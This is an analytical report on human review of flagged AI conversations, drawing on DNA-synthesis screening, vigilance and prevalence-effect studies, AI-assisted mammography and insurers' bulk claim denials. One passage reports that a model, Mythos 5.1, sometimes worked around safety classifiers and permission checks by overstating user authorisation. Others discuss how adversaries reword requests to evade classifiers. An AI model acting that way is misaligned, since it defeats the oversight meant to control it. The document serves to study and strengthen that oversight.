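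The companies also don't disclose reviewer numbers or miss rates for biology. Neither OpenAI's 2025 post nor Anthropic's August and September 2026 posts give the number of biology flags that reach a person, or a response time. Anthropic reported an 85% cut in biology fallbacks, which measures its software rather than its reviewers. OpenAI wrote that it had used earlier launches to "work out the kinks in our human review workflows", but didn't say what the kinks were.

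Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic redacted information useful to attackers from the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse meet its own standard. OpenAI withholds details for the same reason. An attacker could learn a lot from a description of what a classifier misses. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a company employs eight biologists or 80, or that a specialist reads a typical flag within a day. If reviews actually take three weeks, the company has a reason to hide the delay, but the public would also most want to know about it then.

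### Checking the person once

Under vetted access, a company bases its decision on who is asking rather than on the question, checking a user's identity and purpose and then relaxing the model's restrictions for that user. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it was preparing such access for institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an early scheme that offered a less restricted service to select institutions already under contract with the company. OpenAI reviewed their governance and their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. It acknowledged that its standard safeguards could obstruct researchers doing beneficial work.

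More of these programmes opened in 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, in April as a preview for approved organisations (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, university laboratories in the United States have a separate route with its own checks, and buying a subscription does not give access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends this approach to vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

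In June 2026 Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of people who defend computer systems and run infrastructure. Anthropic was cautious because Mythos had taken 31 minutes in testing to write working attack code for a known flaw in the core of Windows, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. By September Anthropic had a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, which it developed with the US government. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at its launch, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad.

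AI companies keep changing which uses are open to the public and which require vetting. Anyone can now use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, but Anthropic still routes requests for attack code to weaker models. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced security abilities of its Astra model to a group of testers at first, then widen defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Many security researchers have a public record of flaws they found and reported responsibly, which gives reviewers something to check that they lack in biology. But many good researchers work alone, with no institution to vouch for them.

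OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the company's general models, has the most detailed public list of requirements. Applicants must supply some of the evidence before approval and make promises about the rest. The second and third columns of this table show what a reviewer could do with each item.

| What OpenAI asks for | What a reviewer could check | What remains on trust |
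|---|---|---|
| Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Documents, and a call to the institution | That the approved person is the one using the account |
| A research purpose that fits the institution's mission | Publications, grants, the institution's own description of its work | What the person intends to do with the answers |
| Channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person in charge of them | Written policies | That anyone follows the policies |
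| Notice within 24 hours of suspected misuse | Nothing in advance | That the institution notices |

An applicant's purpose is the hardest item to verify. A reviewer can confirm that a vaccine institute works on vaccines and employs the applicant, but this only makes the stated project plausible and doesn't prove that it is the real one. OpenAI's terms treat false information as a serious breach of contract, let OpenAI suspend access at its own discretion, and make most customers pay for third-party claims arising from misuse of their access. These terms give a university good reasons to supervise its staff, but they would do little to deter someone planning a mass killing.

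The people making these decisions are employees of the company that sells the service. In the GPT-Rosalind preview, a member of OpenAI's team reviewed each submission, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme in partnership with the US government, but its September announcement does not specify which of them makes the final decision or what a scientist must show. Government involvement could help a great deal if officials check applicants against records a company cannot see, but if they only agreed to the scheme, the check relies on the same documents as before.

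An applicant whose documents are all genuine can still be dangerous. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to targets in the United States, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. The scientist died before any trial, his lawyer maintained that he was innocent, and a panel of the US National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the sender had a real identity, a suitable employer and an excellent reason to study anthrax, so no application form would have stopped him.

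Vetting is much better at keeping out novices than trained insiders. OpenAI sets its "High" threshold for biological capability at the point where a model could meaningfully help a person with only basic relevant training, and few such people could pass as research staff at an established institute. Models now outperform experts at some tasks, which weakens the argument that trained insiders are less of a concern because they already know most of what a chatbot could tell them.

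Approval also means that later reviewers see fewer flags, because a vetted account runs under looser safeguards. A reviewer who does get a flag may give an approved customer the benefit of the doubt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which draws on a meeting of more than 50 experts, lists pairing tiered access with monitoring for unusual behaviour as a policy option. OpenAI's terms make such monitoring easier for approved customers than for ordinary users, because they limit these customers to the activities in their approved application. A reviewer can compare the conversation with the project described in the application and ask the institution about any difference.

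AI models can also be too trusting. According to Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Anthropic also found cases in internal use where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and some related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A reviewer reading the log afterwards could mistake the model's overstatement for permission the user gave.

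### How DNA companies check an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can order it from a company that builds DNA chemically. The customer sends the sequence, and software compares it with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a close match, a specialist decides whether the sequence poses a risk, since harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives. Staff also check that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a plausible use for the DNA. The company can then ship the order, ask for more information, refuse the order, or report the customer to the authorities.

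This system developed piecemeal. In 2002, researchers showed that they could make poliovirus chemically, and in the mid-2000s private groups developed screening software for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes US practice since then as a series of reactive steps by government and industry.

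A reviewer at a DNA company can stop harm before it happens, which is a large advantage over reviewers of chatbot conversations, who usually cannot. The company ships nothing until the check is over, and a customer who is used to waiting days for DNA can wait another day while someone telephones the university. The company also has a delivery address and a physical product. In some respects a sequence is easier to judge than a conversation, because it either matches a known hazard or does not.

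That last advantage is shrinking. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* warns that AI is likely to help people design new sequences with harmful functions that could evade checks for similarity to known hazards. The specialist would then never see the order, just as AI reviewers never see the conversations their classifier misses.

Making the software flag more requests and orders can also cause problems, as BioWatch showed. The US government set up this programme to detect the release of biological agents in cities, but naturally occurring microbes often triggered its alarms. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the false alarms undermined trust in the system and complicated rapid response. The detectors had found real microbes, but there had been no attack. Reviewers of biology flags face a similar ambiguity, but unlike the BioWatch staff, they can question the customer.

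### The 1918 influenza orders

In the best-known test of DNA screening, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) examined whether companies' checks would stop someone from collecting pieces of genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. They sent disguised orders to 38 providers, reportedly with the FBI's approval, and 36 reportedly shipped fragments related to the virus.

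A buyer would still need the skill and equipment to assemble the fragments into an infectious virus, and US rules at the time controlled the reconstructed virus more tightly than separate pieces of its genes. Industry representatives reportedly built on these points, arguing that the companies had sold lawful products to a legitimate customer, since the buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation. On that view, a company that looked into the customer and then shipped had made the right decision.

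The reply answers only part of the result. It would be a good defence for a company whose software flagged the order, whose specialist recognised the sequence and whose staff then established that the customer was trustworthy. But a company that never noticed what it was selling would have shipped the order to anyone, so the reply does not excuse it.

The total of 36 does not show how many companies were of each kind. Let *f* be the share of providers that flagged the order and *r* the share of those flags that led staff to refuse it. If both of the orders that went unfilled were stopped by screening, then

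*f* × *r* = 2/38, or about 5%.

That equation is consistent with very different failures. If all 38 providers flagged the order, staff at 36 of them cleared it, and the failure, if it was one, was almost entirely human. If staff refused every order they saw flagged, only two providers flagged it, and the failure lay with the software or with companies that did no screening. If half the providers flagged the order, staff at 17 of those 19 cleared it.

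The disguise makes a low *f* more likely. The researchers chose it to get past automated screening, which was voluntary, so some providers may not have screened orders at all. Most of the failure therefore probably happened before any specialist looked at a sequence. Confirming this inference would require each company's records of whether it saw a flag and what its staff then did. A better test would include some undisguised orders. If a company's software flagged those and the company still shipped them, a person would clearly have made that decision.

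The test was also much harder on the sequence check than on the customer check. If the buyer really was a biosecurity organisation, staff who looked into it would have found roughly what it claimed to be. To test whether staff could catch an impostor, researchers would need to send one with an invented employer and a false purpose, which is legally and ethically more awkward than disguising a sequence.

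The test is a useful comparison for AI companies mainly because somebody ran it. It worked like a seeded test case, a known example secretly placed in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it, but it covered a whole industry at once. OpenAI's red teamers do something similar when they try to defeat all of its defences from end to end, but OpenAI's 2025 post does not report how often a human reviewer caught them. No outside group has published an equivalent result across AI companies. The 5% figure does not carry over to chatbots, because their classifiers detect different things and do not depend on matching a sequence.

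### New rules since the test

The White House released a screening framework on 29 April 2024, shortly before the results of the influenza test became public. It required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from providers that met screening requirements, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US preparedness agency ASPR. Britain issued its first guidance for DNA providers the same year. In May 2025 the president ordered US agencies to revise or replace the American framework, and the replacement appeared 18 months later.

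In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that manufacture synthetic DNA, signed an open letter asking for laws that would make screening compulsory. FAI, one of the organisers, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in such laws because, if DNA companies reliably stop dangerous orders, a chatbot's mistake is less likely to end in a weapon, and the AI company's reviewers are no longer the last safeguard.

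The new US policy came out on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-training organisation, says the main change is that the policy moves away from relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set screening standards and verify that screeners meet them, and the health department will keep a public list of suppliers that comply. Those suppliers must send orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence) to a verified screener, check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the federal authorities, and keep records of screening and customer dealings for at least eight years. Earlier US guidance only encouraged companies to contact the FBI about worrying orders.

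The duty to report brings in federal investigators, who may have information about the buyer that a company's specialist lacks. The eight years of records would also let investigators re-examine an order that looked harmless when a reviewer cleared it. Anthropic keeps conversations, even flagged ones, for a much shorter time.

The policy still has a large gap because it binds only organisations that receive federal life sciences money. A buyer without such funding can still use a supplier that is not on the list, and an attacker is more likely to be such a buyer than a university. Congress could close the gap with the kind of law the open letter requested. Even for funded researchers, the purchasing requirements had not taken effect by the end of November.

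If the 2024 failure was mostly a software failure, independent verification of screening systems is the right fix, and their performance should be fairly easy to measure. NIST can run known sequences through a system and count how many it catches. Suppliers remain responsible for checking their customers, and testing how well they do this would require regularly sending them test customers with false identities, without warning.

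## What baggage screening and mammography show about attention

Reviewers can miss a dangerous case even when nobody has disguised it, because people are poor at spotting things that rarely appear. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their reviewers' miss rates, so the best evidence comes from other jobs where people search a lot of harmless material for something rare. Psychologists have measured how well radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists do this, and tested ways to help them.

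### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British aircrew on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out.

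In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the deliberately dull task that Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step a second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of its movements, it skipped a step, and the person watching had to report the skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

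Detection dropped after about 30 minutes. According to the National Academies chapter, it fell by about 10% and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Shalev calls the drop drastic. In many later studies, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also tried several remedies. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging people to try harder, improved performance sharply, although waiting for the call had made it worse overall. Warning people to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) class both the phone call and the break as interruptions. They add that feedback on performance also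 helped in Mackworth's work, while urging people to be especially attentive did not. To keep its reviewers attentive, a company should probably try breaks and feedback before reminders about how important the work is.

Attention should decline less when reviewing conversations than when watching the clock. A skipped step on the clock is gone in a second, but reviewers can reread a conversation and set their own pace within a shift. Their work is also more varied. In some experiments with complex displays, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. For reviewers of flagged conversations, the rarity of real cases is probably a bigger problem than the length of the shift.

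### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers, who were not professional screeners, to look for targets in images somewhat like those at an airport checkpoint. Each image stayed on the screen until the volunteer decided. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This rise in misses when targets are rare is called the prevalence effect.

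People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. After a long run of correct "no" answers, they often give up before they have searched for as long as it usually takes to find a target. They also want stronger evidence before they answer "yes". This is sensible in most of life, because a doubtful shape is probably nothing if only one picture in a hundred contains a target. Attention may matter more than either habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of the images, and concluded that most misses of rare targets happened because people's minds had drifted.

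Fleck and Mitroff thought the effect might come mostly from pressing keys too quickly. They had 20 young adults search for tools among other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When targets were rare, people without that key missed 31% of them. People with it missed 10%, so they had often seen the tool and pressed the wrong button out of habit. According to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, later work found that the chance to correct an answer did not remove the effect when the search was difficult. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a conversation probably makes few button errors, but a way to reopen a flag they have just dismissed would take almost no work to add.

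The best test with professionals took place in an American hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of them showed a cancer that a biopsy had confirmed, then or later. The researchers added the cases slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read, up from the usual 0.3%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting in the laboratory, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same ones in the laboratory.

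Most of the cancers that radiologists missed in normal work were visible. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader.

The size of the change also gives a clue to its cause. Psychologists separate two reasons for missing a target. A person may be less able to tell targets from everything else (lower sensitivity, written *d′*), or may demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion, written *c*). If *H* is the share of cancers caught, *F* is the share of healthy cases wrongly reported, and *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, then

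*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion, *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists became stricter in normal work, but they also became worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. If they had only become stricter, the fall in false positives from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but misses rose to 30%. This calculation is rough, because it rests on 50 cancers and the difference in false positives could be chance. The distinction still affects the choice of remedy, because a manager can make reviewers less strict by telling them to escalate more readily and accepting more false positives, but that instruction would not help reviewers who have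 stopped reading carefully.

The two halves of the hospital study differed in more than the number of cancers, because radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, so the real effect would be larger than the one measured. But people may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

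Other medical studies have found little or no effect of prevalence. Gur and colleagues reported in 2003 that prevalence made no significant difference to readers' accuracy in a laboratory, although a later analysis found that the readers' confidence ratings had shifted. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare abnormalities, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. The effect seems to hold for airport staff. In a 2013 study by Wolfe's group, newly trained screeners spotted more banned objects when the objects were common, and kept doing better for a while after the objects became rare again (summarised by Hopkin in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*).

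The 70% catch rate in the invented queue matches the radiologists' rate in normal work, but it may be too high, because real cases made up only one in 1,050 of those flags, against one in 100 in the hospital study. Some kinds of danger would also be far rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who sees a stolen-password case every morning and a weapons case every other year may be good at catching the first and poor at catching the second, and an average catch rate would hide the difference.

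### Putting known threats in the queue

Airports partly address this problem with threat image projection, the best-known use of seeded test cases. The system adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) notes that many countries require the system, and that airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take more training.

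Threat image projection gives managers a measurement they could not get otherwise. Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work a whole career without seeing one, and a bomb that gets through leaves no record at the checkpoint. It is less clear whether the artificial threats also help screeners notice real ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested for that benefit in a laboratory. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, most of them containing a T, made the students better at finding the Ts in the other displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students were not just answering "yes" more often. They also looked longer before answering "no", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

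A second experiment had two possible targets, T and O, and varied how often each appeared among the added displays. People improved mostly at finding the letter they had practised on. Eye tracking then showed that the added targets drew people's gaze towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. Similarly, Wolfe's group had found that water bottles in 44% of X-rayed bags did not help people find the guns that appeared in 1% of them. An airport that adds images of pistols to its screening queue should therefore not expect its screeners to get much better at finding explosives.

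Seeded cases can also make people more likely to answer "yes" without making them better at telling targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe showed volunteers enough extra displays with artificial tumours to raise the share containing targets from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and overall they did not do convincingly better than a conventional pair of readers. In an AI company's queue, a small rise in the false alarm rate would mean many more wrongly banned users, since nearly every flag concerns a harmless person.

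Riz à Porta and colleagues also point out that some projected threats look unrealistic, because of visual artifacts or because nobody would pack a bag that way. If screeners learn to recognise the artificial images, their scores will overstate how well they would detect a real gun.

The alternatives have mostly done worse. Becker and colleagues list several that failed to remove the prevalence effect, including forcing a delay before answering, showing the picture in two halves, and telling people which parts they had not yet looked at. Asking people which item *most resembled* the target, instead of whether a target was present, did remove the effect, but it came back when they then had to decide whether that item was a target. A company could have reviewers pick the most worrying of ten flagged conversations for a colleague to examine, though the colleague would still face the prevalence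 effect.

Seeding would be fairly cheap for AI companies. If a tenth of the cases in the invented queue were seeded, the company would need about 154 reviewers instead of 139, and each would judge about seven seeded cases and 65 real flags a day. After nine five-day weeks, each reviewer would have judged about 315 seeded cases, enough to estimate a miss rate of 30% to within about five percentage points. In that time, a reviewer would see about three real dangerous conversations, and nobody would know about any they cleared by mistake.

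The hospital study also shows how to seed test cases without harming anyone. Evans and colleagues gave each old mammogram a fictitious name and history, blocked it from the official records, and told radiologists that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report. A company that seeds test conversations would need a similar block to keep them from leading to police reports about fictitious people.

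### Experts with a machine's advice

Reviewers of flagged conversations may also have software that summarises a case or suggests a verdict. This could save a lot of time, but it also creates a risk of automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The rating was correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40.

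| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the software's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced group were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of the images wrong. An employer who looked only at results on ordinary days, when the software was right, could not have told which radiologists could catch its mistakes.

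The figures probably exaggerate the danger in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was imaginary. It was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which would be a terrible record for a working product. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without any advice. On the other hand, nobody was pressing them to agree with the software, as an employer might.

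In a smaller experiment, false AI findings did not sway very experienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

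Flagged conversations consist of text, so evidence about advice from language models is more relevant. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

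Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That gap is an average over six cases, and both groups had good advice on three of them. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Their training and the freedom to choose whether to consult it were evidently not enough to protect them from the errors.

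A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a more specific warning on 72 doctors. Half of them saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the ratings of three other language models. These doctors scored significantly higher than those who saw only the recommendations. Unlike a general course on AI, the traffic light showed them which advice to doubt. The traffic light would fail if the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, just as a second review layer fails when the same disguise fools both layers.

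Reviewers of flagged conversations soon learn to discount the flag, because it is so often wrong. The greater risk of automation bias comes from an assistant program that reads the flagged conversation and suggests "harmless". In the invented queue, a program that gave this answer every time would be right for more than 99.9% of flags. Reviewers would have good reason to trust it, even though it would never identify a harmful conversation. A company could reduce the risk by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the program's, but it would lose much of the time the program saves.

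### The Swedish trial

These experiments suggest that experts and AI together may do worse than either alone, but the largest trial of such a combination had a much better result. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI determined how many radiologists would read each image.

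The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial.

In the early results, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, with no significant rise in false positives. But finding more cancers does not prove that a programme misses fewer dangerous ones, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval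 cancer results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance. The trial aimed to show that the new arrangement was no more than 20% worse, and the data ruled out anything more than 18% worse. The rise in the share of cancers caught was statistically significant. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives 53,043 women in the AI group, so the trial's rates imply about 74 extra cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the improvement therefore comes from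 cancers that would not have become apparent within two years. Finding those early may well save lives, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, but the trial has not yet shown this.

Even on the most cautious interpretation, radiologists did 44% less reading with no sign that they missed more cancers. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it doesn't show which part produced this result, but there are some likely reasons.

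Sorting made cancer less rare in the images that got the most attention. If every examination had either one reading or two, a 44% cut in reading means that about 12% had two. In Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate that one in 22 of the examinations with two readers would contain a detectable cancer, compared with about one in 1,070 of the rest. Radiologists who know that an image is in the group with two readers have good reason to keep looking.

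A person also read every image. The software could only reduce the number of readers from two to one, so a cancer with a low score could still be caught. This matters because, in the same Norwegian data, the software gave its top score to only 45% of the interval cancers.

Losing the second reader also mattered less than it might seem. In Wolfe's laboratory experiments, when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. Two radiologists who read hundreds of mostly normal images a week both expect the next one to be normal, while the software that marks areas on the image isn't affected by boredom.

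MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's findings, so automation bias was possible. It may have done little damage because the software was good, and because a mark on an image prompts the radiologist to look again but leaves the diagnosis to them. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the problem. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's score, and that any image with a high enough score went to a joint discussion even if both had cleared it. This method also did better than conventional reading. It takes more work than MASAI's, but it keeps the radiologists' judgements independent of the software.

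### From images to conversations

An AI company could sort its flags in the same way. Suppose that two people read the top-scoring 12% of the 10,000 daily flags in the invented queue and one person reads the rest. If the classifier ranked conversations as well as the Swedish software ranked mammograms, those 1,200 flags would contain about eight of the nine or ten real cases, or one in 145. The 44% saving came from cutting two readings to one, but the invented company starts with one, so it would need 12% more reading. Alternatively, it could keep the same staff by spending five minutes per reading on the top group and about 4.3 minutes on the others. That seems a good trade if the classifier's scores predict real cases that well.

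Reviewing flagged conversations is closer in pace to radiology than to baggage screening. Fleck and Mitroff give 30 to 90 seconds for a typical X-ray scan and fewer than 100 images a day, against three to five seconds for a bag. At five minutes per conversation and 72 a day, reviewers would have more time than either group. A radiologist mostly has to find a spot in a picture, and once someone points to it, other experts can often agree that it was there. In a conversation, the worrying sentence may be easy to see but hard to interpret, because the reviewer has to decide what the writer means by it. The rarity of real threats could still make reviewers less careful. A reviewer who has cleared 1,000 virology students in a row will tend to skim the end of the next conversation and accept an explanation that would have seemed weak on the first day. But nobody has measured the size of this effect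 in people reading flagged chats, and the 30% from mammography is only a plausible guess.

Radiologists also find out whether they were right. A biopsy settles most suspicious cases, and a missed cancer usually grows until someone diagnoses it, which is how the Swedish researchers could count interval cancers. An AI company rarely learns whether a user it banned or cleared was dangerous, so it can give reviewers the kind of feedback that helped in Mackworth's experiments only on seeded cases. Those cases also need agreed answers. A company could use old cases that ended in a conviction, or conversations written by its own red teamers, but experts disagree on borderline cases, where reviewers most need the practice.

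Mammography has no adversary either. Tumours don't adapt to the software's scoring, but a person who wants help with a weapon can reword their questions until they stop attracting attention. Under MASAI's rule, that person would aim for a score low enough to get only one reader. Under the rules at most AI companies, they would try to avoid having any reader at all. Giving a second reader to a random sample of low-scoring flags would at least make a low score less reliable as a way to avoid scrutiny.

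Airport screening faces people who hide things on purpose, but its seeded images can only show threats that somebody has already thought of. Any test cases an AI company might write would have the same weakness. In Becker's experiments, practice helped mainly with targets like the ones people had practised on. Reviewers who train on past cover stories will probably get better at spotting those, but may do no better with new ones.

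## Insurance doctors who signed off algorithmic denials

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reportedly signed hundreds of thousands of refusals to pay without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes that account, and the courts have not yet decided who is right. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, radiologists looked at every image, even when software had already rated it low-risk.

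### How PxDx worked

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 article by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes the insurer's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who joined Cigna to find savings, and his team listed tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would accept them. Software compared the codes on each bill with the list, and Cigna automatically paid claims that matched. The software marked the others for denial and sent them to medical directors, the doctors Cigna employs to rule on claims, because many states require a doctor to review a denial on medical grounds. The medical directors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

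Before PxDx, a nurse and then a doctor handled each denial. This process could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A traditional review would have cost more than that, so the plan only made financial sense if doctors did much less work on each denial than before.

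ProPublica's main example was Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* called this a poor example, though its writer had little doubt that insurers deny claims they should pay.

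### Where the 1.2 seconds comes from

According to company documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000, so three people apparently signed most of the denials. In a separate article, ProPublica reported court testimony suggesting that a medical director at another insurer, Aetna, can rule on 10,000 cases a year, a number Cigna's busiest doctor reached about every five days.

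Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At the five minutes each assumed in the invented queue, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 100 doctors reviewing for six hours every working day of those two months.

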